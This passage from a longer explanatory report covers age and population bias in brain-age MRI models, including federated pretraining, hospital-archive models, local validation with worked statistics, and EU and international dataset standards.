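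The model was less accurate above the age of 25, and the researchers noticed a drop in accuracy in WU1200, one of the smaller outside datasets, whose participants were 22 to 29. They suspect a real difference in the population, because these volunteers' brain volumes also differed from those of the others. Another possible cause, based on the lifespan curves, is that brain anatomy changes more slowly in the twenties than at 10, so a scan holds less information about age. The upper limit of the training ages also matters. Another study scanned a 23-year-old woman on 60 days, and the model's estimates of her age averaged 19.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.58, so they were consistent but about four years too low. If the training ages were spread evenly from 3 to 30, the simplified model of regression to the mean, with noise chosen to match the 2.78-year error, would predict about 22 for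 an average woman of her age, which accounts for only about one of the four years.

A correction for age bias did not improve AgeDiffuse's accuracy. AgeDiffuse was trained on people up to age 30, and UK Biobank's scans start at about 44, so using it alongside a model trained on UK Biobank would still leave out people between those ages. The researchers warn that their data may favour North American and European populations, and they recommend pilot tests in underrepresented groups of patients.

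### Pretraining on hidden parts of a scan

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on broad data, usually without labels, and then adapt to several tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 86 such models and 161 brain imaging datasets. They counted a model as broad enough if its data covered at least two types of imaging, two organs or two brain diseases, so a model trained entirely on people over 60 could qualify. Bias was explicitly considered for only six of the 86 models.

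Many of these models learn by filling in gaps. BrainFedFM takes a cube of 160 × 160 × 160 voxels from a scan, divides it into 1,000 blocks and hides half of them. The network has to rebuild the missing blocks from the visible ones, and it is scored on the hidden voxels alone:

error = Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² / number of hidden voxels

where xᵢ is the true brightness of a hidden voxel and x̂ᵢ the network's guess. To rebuild half a hippocampus from its surroundings, the network has to learn how brains are usually put together. Nobody has to supply a diagnosis or an age, so hospitals can contribute scans without that information. A network that has already learned anatomy may then need fewer labelled scans of children afterwards. But the task has nothing to do with age, and when the error is averaged over all the scans, the kinds of brain that appear most often count the most.

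Yu, Liu and colleagues pretrained BrainFedFM on 164,707 scans from 42 sources. They list the ages for each source, and the totals show a familiar age skew.

| Source of scans | Scans | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 86,995 | 53% |
| ADNI before its fourth phase, with a related study of veterans | 18,629 | 11% |
| Seven studies of young people (ages 12–35) | 5,433 | 3% |
| Four collections of children's scans (ages 1–20) | 1,755 | 1% |
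| Brain tumours in African patients | 300 | 0.2% |

More than a third of the children's scans show tumours, and the youngest age listed is one year. Three Chinese studies of healthy adults provide 1,418 scans, less than 1% of the total. Two of them are among the seven studies of young people. Alcmaeon also began with UK Biobank and reached developmental studies only at its fourth stage.

BrainFedFM tries to limit the influence of the largest sources through federated training. Each site trains a copy of the network on its own scans and sends back the updated weights, never the images, and a central server averages the copies. (The researchers simulated the sites with data they had already obtained.) The usual method gives each site a share proportional to its number of scans, which would give UK Biobank 53% of the influence. BrainFedFM ignores the number of scans and gives site k the share

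wₖ = exp(ψₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ψⱼ)

The priority score ψ is higher for sites that have good information on how anatomy changes with age and for sites whose scans the network still rebuilds badly. If all 42 sites had the same score, the five that hold UK Biobank scans would together have 12% of the influence, and the four children's collections nearly 10%. But the age part of the score depends on comparing age bands, and the youngest band runs from birth to 12. Three of the four children's collections fall entirely within that band, so the age part probably adds little to their scores.

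### Does pretraining improve brain age?

Yu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BrainFedFM and several other networks on two studies outside the pretraining data. SALD scanned Chinese adults aged 19 to 80, and NKI-RS scanned Americans of nearly all ages up to 85. They fine-tuned on all, half or a quarter of the scans outside the test set to see how many labelled scans each network needed. The table gives mean absolute errors in years. FedMAE used the same pretraining scans as BrainFedFM but hid blocks at random and weighted sites by size. S3D was pretrained on the same scans, pooled in one place.

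| Study and labelled scans | No pretraining | S3D | FedMAE | BrainFedFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALD, 395 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| SALD, about 200 | 10.9 | 16.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| SALD, about 100 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| NKI-RS, 1,061 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| NKI-RS, about 530 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| NKI-RS, about 265 | 10.6 | 18.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

BrainFedFM did best in five of the six rows, usually by a small margin. With about 100 scans from SALD, it did slightly worse than a network with no pretraining, and neither did better than guessing the average age for everyone (R² was close to zero for both). Its advantage was clearest with 265 scans from NKI-RS, where it was more accurate than the network without pretraining by 2.4 years and FedMAE by 1.4 years.

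S3D did worse than no pretraining in every row, even though it was pretrained on all 164,707 scans. With about 100 SALD scans, three public models pretrained by other teams were off by 29 to 31 years. Ages in that study have a standard deviation of about 18 years, so nearly every estimate must have been wrong in the same direction. The likely cause is the fine-tuning recipe. With a fixed number of passes, fewer scans mean fewer updates, and the new heads' estimates had probably not yet risen to adult ages. Longer training might have improved these models, so the table is weak evidence about the value of their pretraining. Still, a hospital with 100 labelled scans can't assume that a pretrained network will help. But the trade publication DOTmed reports that BrainIAC, another pretrained brain MRI model whose tasks include brain age, did especially well against narrower systems when labelled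 data were scarce.

Even the best results are worse than those of Pyment, a dedicated brain age model. Without training on any local scans, Pyment had an error of 3.8 years on Canadians aged 20 to 86, compared with 6.3 years for BrainFedFM after fine-tuning on 395 scans from SALD. The two groups of people differ, but training on tens of thousands of scans with known ages appears to work better for this task than pretraining on a larger number without known ages. Pretraining also brought only a modest gain for children with multiple sclerosis, raising the Dice score for outlining their lesions from 0.72 to 0.74 on a test set of six scans.

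Yu, Liu and colleagues plot brain age errors against age but do not compare ethnic groups. So although the data include added Chinese and African scans, the study measures how well the model works for Chinese or African patients only where a whole test dataset, such as SALD, comes from one country.

### Models trained on routine hospital scans

Hospitals scan people of all ages and hold far more scans than any research study. A group at the University of Michigan has trained a series of models on these archives. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026) describes Prima, which learned from over 220,000 MRI studies (a study is everything from one examination). *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, by Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, introduced NeuroVFM in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Health system learning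 achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, reports that NeuroVFM learned from 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes (CT builds its images from X-rays). The model uses neither labels nor radiologists' reports. A news article by Sidharthan (2026), *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans*, adds that it still needs broader validation in other health systems.

Neuro-VL, published in November 2026, is the largest of these models. Zhao and colleagues used 961,683 imaging studies, more than half of them CT, from 440,236 Michigan Medicine patients. They trained an image encoder to match scans with radiologists' reports, then connected it to a language model and trained the combination on 740,000 question-and-answer examples so that doctors can ask about a scan in ordinary words. They tested the model on later scans from the same hospital and on 24 public datasets from 21 countries.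 It beat GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, in 16 of 17 comparisons.

Neuro-VL answered 89.2% of questions about children's scans correctly, against 61.8% for GPT-5.4 and 65.1% for Google's Gemma 4. That is good evidence that a model trained on scans of many sick children can read such scans, at least at the hospital that trained it. But the age comparison has only two groups, under 18 and 18 or over, so it averages newborns with 17-year-olds and 25-year-olds with 85-year-olds. The other subgroup results cover sex and type of disease, not ethnicity. One of the public datasets includes tumour patients from sub-Saharan Africa, but the main MRI result gives it the same weight as 19 others, so a weak performance there would barely change the average.

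Hospital archives resemble the patients a disease-detection model will be used on more closely than cohorts of healthy volunteers do. For a brain age model or a reference chart, however, they replace one skew with another, because hospitals scan people when a doctor suspects a problem, and few healthy 25-year-olds have a brain scan. Suppose hospital patients' brains look three years older than those of ordinary people their age, and UK Biobank volunteers' brains look two years younger. A model trained on the patients would then underestimate the age of ordinary 65-year-olds by three years on average, and a model trained on the volunteers would overestimate it by two.

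Developers could use only the hospital scans that radiologists reported as normal. That would remove tumours and strokes, but not the slight thinning that comes with years of high blood pressure, which a radiologist may consider ordinary at 70 and not report. A 25-year-old with a normal scan after a bout of headaches is probably close to a healthy volunteer, but a 75-year-old with the same report may not be, so the error would grow with age.

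Hospital archives also include only people who have had a scan. The Prima paper notes that strain on MRI services most affects patients in rural and poorly resourced areas. If some of these patients are never scanned, a larger archive from the same hospital will still miss them.

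## What should be tested before a model is used on a new group?

A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know about a brain age model from a modest test on its own population. Correcting the model too early hides the errors the test is meant to find.

1. Compare the new group's ages and background with the training data.
2. Run the unchanged model on healthy local people.
3. Report the mean error, the spread of errors and the correlation with true age for each age band and ethnic group.
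4. Check that the output still relates to health or cognition.
5. Only then correct or fine-tune the model, and test it again on other people.

The Dutch study *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders* shows why each step is needed. It applied the ENIGMA model to 65 adults with no history of psychiatric disorder and 220 patients with depression, anxiety or both. All were under 60 and were scanned in Amsterdam, Leiden or Groningen.

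### Comparing the group with the training data

This step needs a histogram of training ages, which is often missing. *Ultra-fast MRI for brain-age prediction in a real-world cognitive disorders clinic* summarises six public models. It gives the average and spread of the training ages for ENIGMA and two others, but not for DeepBrainNet or Pyment. It also lists the oldest person in Pyment's training data as 95, while Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce give 85. Anyone planning to use Pyment on 90-year-olds would have to ask its developers which figure is right.

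If several models cover the right ages, a team can run them all. *Association of bilingual language use with brain age* used six models because there was no reason to prefer one for its volunteers, and tested whether the differences between groups held up in each. A difference that appears with only one model may come from that model's training data.

The Dutch study would have passed the comparison on paper. Its volunteers were well inside ENIGMA's age range of 18 to 75, and more than 94% of the sample had North European origins. ENIGMA has separate models for men and women, with average training ages of 43.3 for men and 39.0 for women. Weighted by the share of women among the healthy Dutch volunteers, the average training age is 40.5, close to those volunteers' own average of 40.8. Regression to the mean should therefore have had almost no effect on their average prediction.

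### Running the unchanged model

ENIGMA nevertheless overestimated the healthy volunteers' ages by 8.2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3 years. Matching ages therefore do not show that a model works, although a mismatch is a good reason to reject it.

The researchers traced the error to the cortex, which measured thinner in the Dutch scans than in the training scans of people the same age. ENIGMA relies mostly on cortical thickness, so its age estimates were too high. The scanners are the most likely cause, but the study did not scan the same people on both the Dutch and the training scanners, so it could not rule out a real difference between the two groups.

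Testing the model on ten healthy people would usually be enough to show that an average error as large as eight years is not due to chance. They should be the same ages as the future patients and be scanned on the hospital's own machines with its usual settings. The scans should be preprocessed as the model's developers recommend.

The team should also count the scans that fail. The Dutch researchers excluded 12 of 301 people for poor image quality. Checking the remaining scans by eye, they found that FreeSurfer had underestimated the size of the pallidum, a small deep structure, in 27 people, and they substituted the sample's median value. Both steps are reasonable, but if most of the failures came from one group, such as children who move in the scanner, the average errors would leave out the hardest cases.

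Nievelstein and colleagues, writing for the World Federation of Pediatric Imaging, recommend a similar local test before any hospital uses an AI tool on children. For a diagnostic model, the test should check how well the model separates sick children from healthy ones, whether its predicted probabilities match how often disease occurs, and how results differ between subgroups. They object to treating everyone under 18 as one category, since infants and adolescents differ so much. Their advice is based on experience and consensus, not a systematic review of trials.

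### Reporting errors by age and group

For each age band and ethnic group, the report should give the number of people, the mean error, the standard deviation of the gaps between predicted and true age, and the correlation between the two ages, alongside the standard deviation of the true ages. A corrected mean absolute error (MAE) alone can mislead.

*The brain age gap as a predictor of alcohol initiation in adolescence* applied an existing model to adolescents in the American ABCD study. The model's MAE was 2.28 years before correction for age bias and 1.43 years afterwards, compared with a corrected MAE of 1.98 years in its original validation. But its uncorrected predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with true age, and it overestimated age on average. Comparing only the corrected MAEs would therefore give the misleading impression that the model worked better on the new group than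 on the one its developers had tested.

### What subtracting a constant cannot repair

The Dutch researchers subtracted the healthy volunteers' average gap of 8.18 years from everyone's estimate, including the patients'. The table shows the effect on the 65 healthy volunteers. The two approximate figures are calculated from the study's averages and standard deviations, assuming the gaps form a bell curve, and do not appear in the study itself.

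| Measure | Unchanged model | After subtracting 8.18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (years) | +8.18 | 0 |
| MAE (years) | about 9.1 | 5.97 |
| R² | about −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation of the gaps (years) | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Correlation of predicted with true age | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of the gap with true age | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Guessing the group's average age for everyone would have been more accurate than using the model before the subtraction, but clearly less accurate afterwards. The last three rows stay the same because moving every estimate by the same amount does not change the differences between people.

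The correlation of −0.32 means that the gap shrinks by about 0.24 years for each year of age:

slope = −0.32 × 7.27 / 9.78 = −0.24

where 9.78 is the standard deviation of the volunteers' ages. After the subtraction, the model would still overestimate the age of an average healthy 25-year-old by nearly four years and underestimate that of a 55-year-old by more than three. The researchers dealt with this by including age in their statistical comparisons. That works for comparing groups, but it does not change the estimate for any one person.

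A single constant also doesn't account for differences between the three scanning centres. One centre scanned 18% of the healthy volunteers but 35% of the patients. If its scanner had added three years more to the gap than the others, the patients' average gap would have been about half a year larger than the volunteers' even if illness had no effect. The researchers adjusted for the centre in their comparisons. A hospital correcting individual patients' results would need a separate constant for each scanner.

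The constant is uncertain. With 65 people and a standard deviation of 7.27 years, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.4 to 10 years. It was also estimated only from people aged 21 to 57, so it is weak evidence about the error at 75.

### How many people the test needs

Finding a small difference in accuracy between two groups takes far more people than finding an eight-year error. The number needed in each group is roughly

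n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors and Δ is the difference in MAE that the test should be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.9 years. With σ at 3 years, detecting a difference of half a year takes about 565 people in each group.

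| Difference in MAE (years) | People needed in each of two equal groups | People needed in the new group if the other is very large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 565 | 280 |
| 1 | 140 | 70 |
| 2 | 35 | 18 |

The last column shows that adding more White volunteers helps only up to a point. Detecting a half-year difference still takes at least about 280 people from the new group, no matter how many White volunteers there are.

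The ADNI sample in the four-model comparison had 83 Black participants, including patients, but the ethnicity analysis used only the 535 cognitively normal people. If all 83 were cognitively normal, a comparison of MAEs could have reliably detected a difference of at least about one year. If Black participants were cognitively normal as often as everyone else in the sample, the analysis included about 40 of them, and the difference would have to be at least about 1.4 years to be reliably detected.

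Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce compared signed gaps between predicted and actual age and found significant differences involving Black participants in the two best models. Signed gaps reveal a consistent error much more easily than the mean absolute error (MAE) does. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 years in two groups, and a model has no average error in one but overestimates everyone's age in the other by 2 years. The MAE is 3.2 years in the first group and only 3.6 in the second, because the shift makes some people's errors smaller. Detecting the shift takes about 63 people in each group with the mean signed gap, compared with about 670 with the MAE. The MAE is still useful for finding a model that is noisier in one group without being biased.

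A hospital testing a model on 40 people from a minority group should report a confidence interval for the difference in error between them and the comparison group, as well as whether that difference was significant. For mean absolute error (MAE), the interval would extend about a year either side of the estimate, even with several hundred people in the comparison group. Several hospitals could pool their results to narrow the interval. The two groups should also be similar in age.

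### Checking that the output still relates to health

A model can estimate age poorly and still distinguish sick people from healthy ones. Even for ENIGMA, which had a mean absolute error of 13.8 years on cognitively normal ADNI volunteers, the gap between predicted and actual age differed significantly between those volunteers, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. This is good evidence that the gap carries information about disease in older Americans.

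In the Dutch study, the patients' gaps were 1.75 years larger than the healthy volunteers' after adjustment for age, sex, education and scanning centre, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting for antidepressant use as well raised it to 2.6 years, which was significant. The researchers also tested 26 possible links with symptoms, health, lifestyle and biological stress, and only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. People with more bodily symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep and aches, had larger gaps, by about four years for each point on the symptom scale. Subtracting 8.18 years could not create or remove any of these results.

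Such links are too weak to guide an individual patient's care. A difference of 2.6 years is about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen patient would have a larger gap than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 60% of the time. The researchers say the gap varies too much within groups to be useful in a clinic.

This check has to include people from the new group, because changes in the Singaporean children's gaps were related to later cognition only after fine-tuning. The analysis also has to adjust for age.

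### Choosing a correction

The choice of repair depends on the test results. Subtracting a constant suits an error that is the same at every age, rescaling suits an error that falls steadily with age, and fine-tuning suits a model that gives people of different ages similar estimates. For diagnostic tools, Nievelstein and colleagues similarly list changing the threshold, recalibrating and retraining as options.

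After adjusting the model in any way, the team should test it on people whose scans were not used for the adjustment. The same 65 Dutch volunteers were used to estimate the constant and to measure the corrected MAE of 5.97 years. This makes the result only slightly too optimistic, because just one number was estimated from their scans. Fine-tuning a network and testing it on the same people could make the result much more over-optimistic. A new scanner or a software update is a reason to repeat the test.

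### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to do part of this work for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The data used to build these systems must adequately represent the people they are meant for, and developers must look for and correct biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination.

These rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then,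 and it covers quality management. Developers therefore lack an official European standard for judging whether their data are representative enough.

Two provisions could weaken the act's effect on brain imaging. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, systems already on the market in August 2028 will have to comply only if their design later changes "substantially", which the regulation does not define. The European Commission may also limit particular requirements of the act where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

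Another amendment should make local testing easier. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, but the AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amended act extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, which would include hospitals.

In the United States, hospitals often cannot make even the comparison on paper. Hua and colleagues cite research on AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that the ages of study participants were missing for 81.6% of the devices and that fewer than one in five devices were approved for use in children. Doctors may use adult tools on children anyway when no children's version exists.

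The most detailed recommendations on datasets come from STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), an international project. It published its *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023) after two years of work. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients. Participants voted on draft items in three online rounds and at a final meeting, where an item needed at least 70% support to stay in.

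Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who compile datasets, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). These include providing a plain-language summary. The University of Birmingham's *New standards released to ensure medical AI is safe and effective* adds that the recommendations cover how to collect and report age, sex, race and ethnicity, and call for open reporting of a dataset's limitations. The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test AI. Alderman and colleagues want developers to test how their choices affect performance across groups, particularly those with worse health. These groups can be defined by a combination of characteristics, such as age and gender. The researchers warn that categories like "other" or "mixed" can hide small populations.

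Nievelstein and colleagues ask for similar detail on children, with results reported separately by age, sex, ethnicity and place. In support, they cite the reporting guidelines CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials of AI, and ACCEPT-AI, for research that uses children's data.

Alderman and colleagues intend the voluntary STANDING Together recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. They also regard missing information about a dataset as a limitation in itself. That would apply to the 12 of 24 public Alzheimer's datasets whose documentation omits participants' ethnicity.
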